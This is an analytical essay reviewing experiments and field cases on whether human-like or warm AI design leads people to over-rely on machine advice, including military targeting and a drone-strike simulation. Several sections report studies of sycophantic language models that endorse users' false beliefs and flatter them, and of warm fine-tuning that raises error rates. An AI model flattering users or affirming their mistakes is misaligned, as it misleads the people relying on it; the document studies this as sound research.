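**Time pressure** fits the Lavender case best, if the reports of 20-second reviews are accurate. It may also have affected the analyst, who worked during a war, although nobody has described the analyst's deadlines. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a congressional hearing held two days before the CNN story. Witnesses there raised the general concern that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

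**Hidden sources** fit the ship case better. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of what it is based on. An analyst who receives one answer merged from three databases may be unable to tell which of them produced an alarming result, which would be clear from searching each one separately.

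The third explanation is **weak checking by the organisation**. CNN found that American military and intelligence bodies use different AI systems with different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The analyst's mistake spread far before anyone examined it. Better checks might have stopped it sooner, even if the analyst had completely believed the chatbot.

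These explanations can also work together. An analyst in a hurry has less time to look for hidden sources and is more likely to count on someone else to check the result.

### Automation that talks

People who blame human-like design can accept all of this evidence and still disagree with the conclusion. The experiments with plain machines show that people can rely too much on a machine that isn't human-like, but human-likeness could still make the problem worse. Smoking causes lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it. Skitka's students followed wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time when a plain message gave them. The experiment tested only one version of the aid, so we can't tell whether a confident voice would have raised that figure, say to 80 per cent, or left it unchanged.

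The ship case is even harder to interpret because a chatbot is both automation and a conversational partner. The analyst may have accepted its answer because it came quickly and would have taken hours to check, and because the chatbot had usually been right. All of this could be true of a database that doesn't converse. Or the analyst may have been swayed because the reply addressed the question directly and sounded like a confident, well-informed colleague. Both influences were present. Even a full transcript might not show which of them mattered, and the analyst might not know either.

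Research on language models can be cited for both sides. Defense One (2026) reported on a Wharton business school study describing a "cognitive surrender", in which people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. This resembles Bainbridge's inattentive operator. The same article cited a Princeton study which found that the way a popular chatbot spoke to users gave them false confidence, which seems to be an effect of conversation. But the people in the Wharton study were also using a conversational system, so that study doesn't isolate the effect of automation any better than the ship case does.

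Comparing field cases doesn't show whether conversation makes a difference. Lavender reportedly produced targets for approval and held no conversations, whereas the analyst used a chatbot, and people seem to have checked the output too little in both cases. But the cases also differed in the time available, the number of decisions, the rules for approval and the consequences of delay, and any of these differences could have hidden an effect of conversation. No one knows how often analysts catch a chatbot's mistakes either, because the mistakes they correct don't reach the news.

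Some of the proposed explanations may depend on the conversational form. A chatbot can hide its sources by blending them into a paragraph, as a person would when answering aloud, while a list of search results leaves them visible. If the analyst overlooked a weak source for that reason, the conversational format contributed to the error even if the analyst never attributed a mind to the machine. Showing the sources and removing the conversation are separate design changes, and only a controlled comparison can show which one matters.

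## Do human-like features change decisions?

A fair test of human-likeness gives people the same advice from machines that seem more or less human, then records what they decide. Many experiments on human-like design only ask people how much they trust the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) also recorded people's decisions in simulated drone strikes.

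### Advice from a robot that was guessing

Participants watched eight aerial photographs of buildings flash past, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a tick for enemy fighters or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never found out which answers were right. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

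The robot couldn't process the photographs. It contradicted half of the participants' first answers, whether or not those answers were right, so its advice was useless.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with a life-sized humanoid robot that gestured, changed its facial expression and commented on their choices. They reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed with them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. Their decisions about whether to fire went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent of disagreements. About half the students had the robot in the room and the rest saw it projected on a screen, but this made no detectable difference to their decisions.

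The second experiment, run online with 423 adults in the United States, varied how human the machine seemed. One group worked with the animated humanoid from the first experiment. Another had a box with cameras, with the same voice and remarks as the humanoid. A third group had the same box, which introduced the task aloud in the same way but then only displayed its verdicts as text. Participants later rated the machines from 1 to 5.

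| Machine | Identifications reversed after disagreement | Rated human-likeness | Rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive humanoid | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Interactive box | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Plain box | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

Across all three groups, people reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the machine disagreed and 2.2 per cent when it agreed. Disagreement from any machine thus raised the rate by about 65 percentage points. The increase was three or four points larger when the machine talked back. A human body did not add to it, since people reversed slightly fewer identifications with the humanoid than with the box that had the same voice.

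Accuracy in the online experiment fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent after a disagreement. This drop is a little larger than the other published figures can explain, though it would be severe even without the discrepancy. If people had abandoned right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have been about 45 per cent. Holbrook and colleagues report that people abandoned right answers less often than wrong ones, so accuracy should have been above that.

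### How much did talking back matter?

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people trusted the most human-like machine modestly more than the plain one. However, the signs in their statistical results don't match the labels, which weakens the evidence.

As labelled, the results imply that about 99 per cent of people gave way to the plain box and slightly fewer to the humanoid. The raw percentages contradict both points. The results do fit the percentages if the software modelled the chance of keeping an answer and used disagreement as the baseline. On that reading, the two interactive machines changed the log odds of a reversal after disagreement by 0.17 and 0.21. The raw percentages give similar values, 0.13 and 0.17.

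But on the same reading, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.33 and 0.24, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The significant result that Holbrook and colleagues report is an interaction, which compares the machines' effect after disagreement with their effect after agreement. It depends partly on the few times people changed their minds even though the machine had agreed with them, and we can learn little about deference from those cases.

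The decisions to fire give slightly better support. After a disagreement, the interactive machines had more influence on these decisions than the plain one, but the differences were barely significant (p = 0.048 and 0.044). The interactive machines also restated their view just before this decision, with remarks such as "I still think these are allies", while the plain one stayed silent. People may have followed the advice because they heard it twice, rather than because the machine was interactive. A text display that repeated its verdict would have separated the two explanations.

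A larger effect of human-likeness is still possible. By a rough calculation, the true difference in reversals between the humanoid and the plain box could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 7 points. The machines also differed less than their designers intended. Participants rated the humanoid only 2.61 on average for human-likeness, and the plain box had already spoken to them during the introduction, so nobody took advice from a display that had never used a human voice.

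The humanoid did affect people's confidence in their answers. On a 100-point scale, people who kept their original identification lost 10.6 points of confidence when the humanoid disagreed with them and 7.1 points when the plain box did. People who changed their identification gained less confidence with the humanoid (2.6 points) than with the plain box (6.8).

### Was this overtrust?

The robot was guessing and people believed it, so they trusted it more than its performance deserved. It is harder to say that they reasoned badly. Suppose a participant is 65 per cent sure of an answer and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, there are two ways for them to disagree. The participant is right and the robot wrong with a probability of 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13, and the participant is wrong and the robot right with a probability of 0.35 × 0.80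 = 0.28. Once they have disagreed, the chance that the participant is right is:

0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.28) ≈ 0.32

The participant should switch, because the robot's answer now has a 68 per cent chance of being right. When there are only two possible answers, the general rule is to side with whoever is more likely to be correct. If the participant had known that the robot was guessing, the same calculation with 0.50 in place of 0.80 would have left them 65 per cent sure of their own answer, with no reason to switch.

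Participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating its ability 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85 in the online experiment. Given those ratings, they were almost too reluctant to defer to it, since they kept a third of the answers it disputed. They tended to keep the answers they felt surest about, which is also sensible. Holbrook and colleagues found that people who rated the robot more highly relative to themselves were more likely to change their answers.

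The mistake therefore lay mostly in what participants believed about the robot, and the experiment had encouraged that belief. The researchers introduced the robot as a partner. It said it was programmed to process this kind of image but could be wrong. It turned towards the photographs as though looking at them, and it agreed with the participant's answer in the practice round. After that, participants did not find out whether its advice was good.

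Twelve rounds were too few to reveal that the robot was guessing, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have realised something was wrong when it disputed half their answers. A robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would agree with a person who was right 65 per cent of the time in 59 per cent of rounds, or about seven out of 12, and the guessing robot agreed in six. Someone who first thought the robot was equally likely to be competent or guessing should have finished only 55 per cent sure that it was guessing.

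Human form contributed little to the false belief. Participants rated the humanoid's intelligence at 4.00 and the plain box's at 3.97. They thought highly of any machine that claimed it could do the job. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people expect machines to be good at identifying images, and that a human-like body might matter more in a social task, such as judging a stranger's intentions or negotiating.

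### Effects on ratings and effects on behaviour

Holbrook and colleagues' small effect on decisions fits a long-standing pattern. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, combined the results of 25 studies that compared computer interfaces with and without a human-like figure. The figure affected people's answers in questionnaires and interviews significantly more than their behaviour, such as how well they performed a task or remembered information. Even when both kinds of outcome were combined, adding a face explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in results, equivalent to a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation between people who saw a face and people who didn't.

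The overall result for robots was more favourable. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect. However, most of those studies measured how people perceived the robot, and there was no positive effect on task performance. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021), a meta-analysis of service robots, found that the effect of human-likeness on customers' intention to use a robot depended on the type of robot and the type of service. Neither intention to use a robot nor task performance, which can improve or worsen for many reasons, directly measures whether people accept a robot's wrong advice.

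*The Mind in the Machine*, a 2014 study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, shows how much findings can depend on what researchers count as trust. The study put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had an automated car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some had the same automated car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The voice followed the script that an experimenter read to drivers of the unnamed automated car, so both groups received much the same information. On the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car.

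Waytz and colleagues report that drivers trusted Iris more than the unnamed car. Their overall score combined eight questions about trust with measures of how much the crash raised a driver's heart rate and how startled the driver looked on video. These two physical reactions accounted for much of the difference. Drivers of Iris stayed significantly calmer, but their answers to the eight questions did not differ significantly from the other group's (p = 0.14).

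Staying calm in a crash that hardly anyone could avoid doesn't show that drivers would choose to rely on the car, because a friendly voice might soothe people without convincing them that the car drives well. The researchers also measured how long drivers looked away from the road, which is much closer to the lapse that worries safety engineers. Drivers in both automated cars looked away less than 3 per cent of the time, so there was almost no inattention to compare. Each drive lasted only about six minutes, and people may take longer than that to become careless.

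The study's explanation for the effect is also open to question. Waytz and colleagues found that drivers who anthropomorphised the car more also trusted it more. But they measured anthropomorphism by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A driver could rate the car highly on all of these just because it seemed like an excellent machine. The result on blame is more distinctive of anthropomorphism. Drivers of Iris blamed the car and its makers less for the crash than drivers of the unnamed car did. The other vehicle was plainly at fault, so this leniency did no harm in the simulator. If operators were equally lenient towards a named system that really had failed, they might report fewer of its faults.

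### Seeing a machine as human and trusting it

The largest recent experiment separates the effect of a chatbot's design from the effect of how people perceive it. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They varied its image (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), its name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156") and its writing style (friendly or mechanical). Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

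The design had a small effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Most of that effect came from the friendly writing style, and the researchers detected no effect from the human name. None of the combinations significantly affected trust in the chatbot's competence (p = 0.60) or goodwill (p = 0.28). But people who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for competence and 0.59 for goodwill.

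Only the design was randomly assigned, so only the results on design show cause and effect. The correlations could arise because seeing a machine as human makes people trust it, or because people who like an adviser rate it highly on everything. Reani and colleagues favour the causal explanation, but even if it is correct, the design could raise trust only slightly. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 on a 7-point scale, and each point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.22 more trust in competence. Multiplying the two gives a gain in trust of about 0.06 of a point. An effect that small would be hard to detect even with 1,256 people and would matter very little to any one of them.

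The findings on risk are mixed. People who trusted the chatbot's competence saw less risk in following its advice, which fits the fear that human-like design makes people feel too safe. But people who saw the chatbot as more human reported slightly more risk overall (a correlation of 0.10). Reani and colleagues suggest that warmth may seem out of place in financial advice and arouse suspicion. Their abstract and detailed results conflict on knowledgeable users. According to the abstract, seeing the chatbot as more human indirectly raises these users' sense of risk. In the detailed results, the indirect path through competence lowers it for everyone, though less for those who know more. The researchers did not ask anyone to invest, so the study can't show whether either tendency changes what people do.

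Culture may be another source of inconsistency. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that human-like design made people anthropomorphise AI more, but that its effects on trust and engagement varied around the world. Most of Reani and colleagues' participants were American.

### Can a friendly manner hide unreliability?

A human-like feature could do harm without changing average trust if it made good and bad systems harder to tell apart. *Human or Machine* (Bailey, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, comes closest to testing this. In one experiment, 44 people, nearly all students, played 30 rounds in which they had 90 seconds to work out where in the world a street photograph was taken. They took advice from a supposed human teammate, who was right 30 per cent of the time, and from an AI that was right either 90 or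 60 per cent of the time. For half the participants, the AI was a warm, enthusiastic character called Pixie, and for the other half it simply stated its answer. Participants saw the correct location after each round.

They also used a slider to indicate which teammate had influenced them, from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI.

| AI teammate | Influence of the AI | Rated performance of the AI | Locations correct |
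|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 90% accurate | 76.8 | 87.2 | 73% |
| Pixie, 90% accurate | 68.8 | 79.0 | 69% |
| Plain, 60% accurate | 61.5 | 75.0 | 46% |
| Pixie, 60% accurate | 65.2 | 77.0 | 54% |

People using the plain AI rated its influence 15 points higher when it was reliable than when it wasn't, but with Pixie the gap was under 4 points. Performance ratings showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 12 points for the plain AI and 2 for Pixie. In signal detection theory, this would count as a loss of sensitivity, because Pixie's users were on average no more willing to follow it than the plain AI's users were, but they seemed less aware of how good it was. Telling an operator in that position to trust the system less would not help.

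But the evidence for this is thin. Each version of the AI had only 11 users. The difference between the two gaps in influence only just reached significance (p = 0.042), and the difference in performance ratings did not (p = 0.099). Bailey concludes that human-like qualities can reduce the loss of trust when an AI is unreliable, but the direct comparison doesn't establish this. When the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time, Pixie's 65.2 and the plain version's 61.5 did not differ significantly (p = 0.73).

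The task scores complicate the warning further. Few people can recognise an unfamiliar street, so participants' scores probably depended mainly on how often they followed the AI. Even the unreliable AI was twice as accurate as the human teammate, so following it was the best policy. Participants got 54 per cent right with the unreliable Pixie and 46 per cent with the unreliable plain AI. If Pixie's manner persuaded them to follow it more, doing so helped them. The difference in scores could also be chance (p = 0.11, after correcting two labels in the thesis that appear to have been swapped).

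The periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues, with twice as many participants, found no such loss of sensitivity when a voice sounded more human but carried no information. It should count for more because it measured decisions rather than impressions. But a voice with random inflections differs from a character with a name and a warm personality. Nobody has repeated Bailey's comparison with enough people to settle the matter.

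### Why reported trust and reliance diverge

Trust ratings can stay the same while behaviour changes, even when a machine has no human-like features. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people online whether a pattern contained more blue or orange squares. After each person's first answer, an aid gave its own, and the person could then change theirs. The aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other half.

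Participants rated their trust 31 times, and the ratings stayed roughly flat in both groups. But their behaviour changed, with people who had the improving aid becoming more willing to switch to its answer and people who had the deteriorating aid becoming less willing. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence on a system can change independently of trust.

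One reason is that a trust rating concerns the machine in general, whereas a decision compares the machine's answer with the operator's own in a particular case. Suppose an operator is 65 per cent sure of a judgment and believes an aid to be right 90 per cent of the time. After some errors, the operator lowers that estimate to 75 per cent. Reported trust has fallen a long way, but the operator still follows the aid because it seems more likely to be right. If the estimate falls further, to 60 per cent, the operator should stop. Trust can therefore fall a good deal without affecting behaviour, until a small further drop leads the operator to stop following the aid.

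Operators can also rely on an aid more without trusting it more. They will follow it more on a foggy night than on a clear one, because their own judgment is worse in fog. Holbrook and colleagues found a similar pattern across individual decisions. People who deferred to the machine had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100 in their answer, compared with about 67 for those who kept their answer.

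Ratings also reflect feelings that may not affect decisions. Bailey's participants liked Pixie more than the plain AI, and drivers warmed to CARA, but people can like a machine and still ignore its directions. Decisions depend on effort too, as they seem to have for Skitka's busy students, who relied too much on an aid they underrated.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of experiments on AI advice, found that people who reported less trust in a system did not consistently rely on it less. A designer therefore can't prove that a feature is safe or dangerous from its effect on trust ratings. Few of the studies in the review had measured what people did after a system's performance got worse, which is when their behavior matters most in a control room.

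### Does experience remove the effect?

Carter and colleagues expect the effect of appearance to fade with experience, as it did for the robots with human-like head movements. Bailey's experiment fits this less well. Over 30 rounds, the 90 per cent accurate AI made about three mistakes and the 60 per cent accurate one made about 12. Participants saw every mistake, yet Pixie's users rated the two AIs almost equally. But Bailey's published averages cover the whole session, so they don't show whether the effect was shrinking by the end.

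People can learn from experience only if they see the results of their decisions. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately gave no feedback, because in many grave decisions nobody learns the truth in time, or at all. A doctor sorting casualties rarely finds out what would have happened with a different order of treatment. Military records can be misleading as well as incomplete. If officials presume that people killed in a strike were combatants unless someone proves otherwise, they will record a targeting system's mistakes as successes. An operator could work with such a system for years and become more confident in it without learning how accurate it is.

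None of these experiments followed anyone for more than one session, so they can't show what happens after people have worked with a machine for months. By then, people may no longer be swayed by its friendly manner, or they may have stopped watching for its mistakes.

### Students, volunteers and trained operators

Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and call for studies of soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. Their participants still appeared to take the task seriously. In both experiments, they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, as one would expect if they were reluctant to kill by mistake. If trained operators share this reluctance, they may resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire.

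The rate at which people gave way almost certainly won't carry over to other settings, since it differed even between the two experiments. The online volunteers were less accurate than the students to begin with (65 per cent against 72) and gave way more often (67 per cent against 58), as expected from the calculation about disagreement. However, the groups also differed in age and setting.

Expertise may reduce the influence of a human-like manner. In Reani and colleagues' study, each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with about 0.25 more trust in the chatbot's competence among people who thought they knew little about finance, and 0.17 more among people who thought they knew a lot. However, participants rated their own knowledge, so confident amateurs may have counted as knowledgeable, and nobody in the study was giving professional advice.

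Training should also make operators better at the task, which gives them less reason to defer. An analyst who is right 90 per cent of the time, and who believes an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, should still be 69 per cent sure of an answer that the aid disputes, and so should keep it. But if a manufacturer or a commanding officer has convinced the analyst that the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, that confidence should drop to 32 per cent, the same as for the participant who was only 65 per cent sure and thought the robot 80 per cent accurate. A skilled operator who overestimates the aid's accuracy would then have as much reason to defer as that participant, whether or not the aid had a face.

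## Do warm, fluent language models raise the risk?

Giving a robot a face doesn't change its advice. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, the humanoid and the plain box both gave random advice, so the only possible difference was how readily people followed it. The human-like part of a language model is its wording, which also conveys its advice. Training a model to write more kindly may therefore change its advice as well as how people respond to it.

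### Warm models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, informal wording and validation of the user, while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained each model further (fine-tuned it) on these warmer replies.

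The warm models got more answers wrong on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, with an average rise of 7.4 points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these averages. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), under the same title, gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models dismiss the idea as a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response."

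The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as that the user felt sad or believed a wrong answer.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A remark about the stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

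The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the gap with nothing added was 6.8 points.

Operators often tell a control system what they think is wrong, though they seldom tell it that they are sad. A message like "I think it's the feed pump, can you check?" contains a belief that may be false, and the warm models were more likely than the originals to endorse such beliefs. Mentioning how much depended on the answer did not narrow the gap.

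Fine-tuning can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. Shorter replies explain little of the increase, since warmth still added 7.0 points after an adjustment for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

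Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A hospital or power company that chose an assistant using these tests could therefore miss the problem. It would need to test the assistant on messages like those its staff send, including some that contain a wrong guess.

All five models date from 2024, and developers may now train for warmth in ways that protect accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues say other methods might not have the same effect. They measured only the models' answers, so their study doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the extra errors.

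### Trust doesn't have to rise

Warmth could raise the risk by making people trust a model more while making it less accurate, but the evidence that a warm tone raises trust is weak. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 adults in the United Kingdom to decide on the budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants read the experts' recommendation, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Every version used the same arguments, but the warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis.

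The warm tone had no significant effect on trust or on decisions. With every version of the assistant, between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth by itself made that drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, but the difference disappeared when the assistant also related its explanations to the person's job or hobbies. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. Emojis are also a crude form of warmth, and participants already rated the neutral assistants as fairly warm (4.49 out of 7).

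But people can also come to overtrust a model because it gets worse. If training a model to be warm causes it to make more mistakes, an operator who trusts it as much as before now trusts it too much, and may not notice any change. Warmth in a language model therefore matters more than a friendly face on a robot, because a face can cause overtrust only by changing the operator's mind.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

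A language model can also express doubt in the first person, as a colleague would. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 American crowdworkers answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but…", and the third saw none.

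People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (75 per cent against 81) and gave more correct answers (73 per cent against 64). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not significant. But agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups either, so these results don't prove that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. People without the AI were the most accurate, with 74 per cent correct.

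The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about whether an answer was wrong, like the random inflection in the periscope experiment rather than the informative one. Such hedges should change how readily people accept an answer (c) without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Kim and colleagues did not calculate these measures, but their averages allow a rough estimate.

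| Answers shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

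Within the first-person group, the hedge made people less likely to accept an answer but barely changed their discernment. But that group was more discerning overall than the group that saw no hedges, even about answers without a hedge. Perhaps seeing some hedged answers reminds people to check all of them. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, so this explanation needs separate testing.

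People also inferred different reasons for the doubt from the two kinds of hedge. In the first-person group, 21 per cent attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7 per cent in the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. If only the aid seems unsure, an operator may think another source could have the answer, but if the matter itself seems unclear, there may seem little point in looking.

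Hedging in the first person did not make the system seem more human. People rated its human-likeness at 3.00 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.07 without them. But they were less willing to use the system again when it hedged this way, which could lead to disuse of a good system.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on a model's answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgments. Even so, a model that says "I am certain" too freely could do much more harm than one with a pleasant manner.

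A newer experiment suggests that hedging can help people judge an AI's suggestions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept moves that an AI suggested on a board. When the AI hedged its descriptions, they accepted wrong moves less often than when it didn't, by 20.7 percentage points, though this result only just reached significance (p = 0.049). They were also 15.9 points better at telling good moves from bad ones. People who could see the board decided about as well as those who received hedged descriptions, so letting operators see the evidence may work as well as telling them how doubtful it is.

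Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges to designers, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

### An adviser that agrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It is especially harmful when people use a model to check their own judgment. Suppose an engineer choosing between two possible causes of a fault is right 80 per cent of the time, and then asks an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 2 faults in 100, and when they agree, they will be right 97 per cent of the time.

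Now suppose that the aid endorses half of the engineer's wrong diagnoses but is as accurate as before when the engineer is right. Its accuracy falls only from 90 to 82 per cent, but the aid and the engineer are now both wrong about the same 10 faults in 100, five times as many as before. When they agree, they are right only 88 per cent of the time. The decline would look modest if measured by the aid's accuracy alone, and the engineer would probably not notice it, because the aid would agree with the engineer more often.

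In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew a little about machine learning to repair two faulty programs each, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a chatbot that corrected mistaken ideas. On average, the students achieved 5 per cent of the possible improvement with the sycophantic chatbot, which was not significantly above zero, and 49 per cent with the other.

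The students relied on the two chatbots about equally, but the sycophantic one gave them worse advice. They followed unhelpful advice in 47 per cent of their interactions with it and about 3 per cent of those with the other. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent noticed no difference between them. One student who had made a series of useless repairs on the sycophantic chatbot's advice said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

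The difference between the two chatbots in this experiment was larger than most users would encounter. Another model, which had the solutions to the exercise, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed the misconceptions, and the other corrected them. An ordinary chatbot isn't told what the user has misunderstood, so it would correct fewer mistakes than the corrective chatbot did and probably endorse fewer than the sycophantic one. The researchers also encouraged students to state their guesses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

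Agreement seems to raise trust slightly. In the two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who used a sycophantic model trusted its competence 6 to 8 per cent more than those who used a non-sycophantic one. They were also 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Yazan and colleagues' warm assistant praised people's questions but never took their side, which may be why it didn't increase users' trust.

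*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a test in which a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic. Two hundred people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails. They rated the most accurate version as less trustworthy than the ordinary one, and as less respectful and satisfying than any of the others. The two sycophantic versions earned no better ratings than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable.

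Participants discussed matters of opinion and asked for help with emails, so they had little chance to find out which version was more accurate. Their ratings mostly reflect how people react to disagreement. These reactions had limited consequences. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

What an AI says also seems to matter more than how it sounds. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), members of the public guessed a diagnosis and then heard an AI confirm or contradict it in a human-like or a machine-like voice. The voice made no difference. Confirmation made people more confident, and contradiction often led them to change their minds, whether or not the AI was right.

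### Learning that a model is wrong

Operators could protect themselves by noticing a model's mistakes and relying on it less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people hold five conversations with a language model about questions in science, logic and probability. The model always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong one in others. The researchers used the first four conversations to establish the model's track record and the fifth to measure how much people still relied on it.

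When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for one with a bad record. Without this feedback, a model that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that had been right every time. The questions were hard enough that people answering alone were right about half the time, so they had little to check the model against. Participants also relied heavily on the model from the start and withdrew their trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

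The same research comes closest to answering whether conversation adds to the influence of automation, a question the Chinese ship left open. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a model were much more persuasive than a plain message giving only its answer. But a conversation also contains arguments and replies to objections, so this doesn't show that people yielded because the model seemed human. Another of their experiments suggests that this wasn't the reason, because language models persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and human advisers only 65 per cent. If seeming human were what mattered, the human advisers should have done at least as well as the models.

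Fluent argument therefore looks like a more important cause than human-likeness. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that users can mistake polished writing for reliability, partly because models generate invented facts as fluently as true ones. Manner may still matter, since flattery had the strongest association with success among the strategies that Jones and colleagues identified in the conversations. But nobody assigned flattery at random, so it may only have accompanied other effective tactics.

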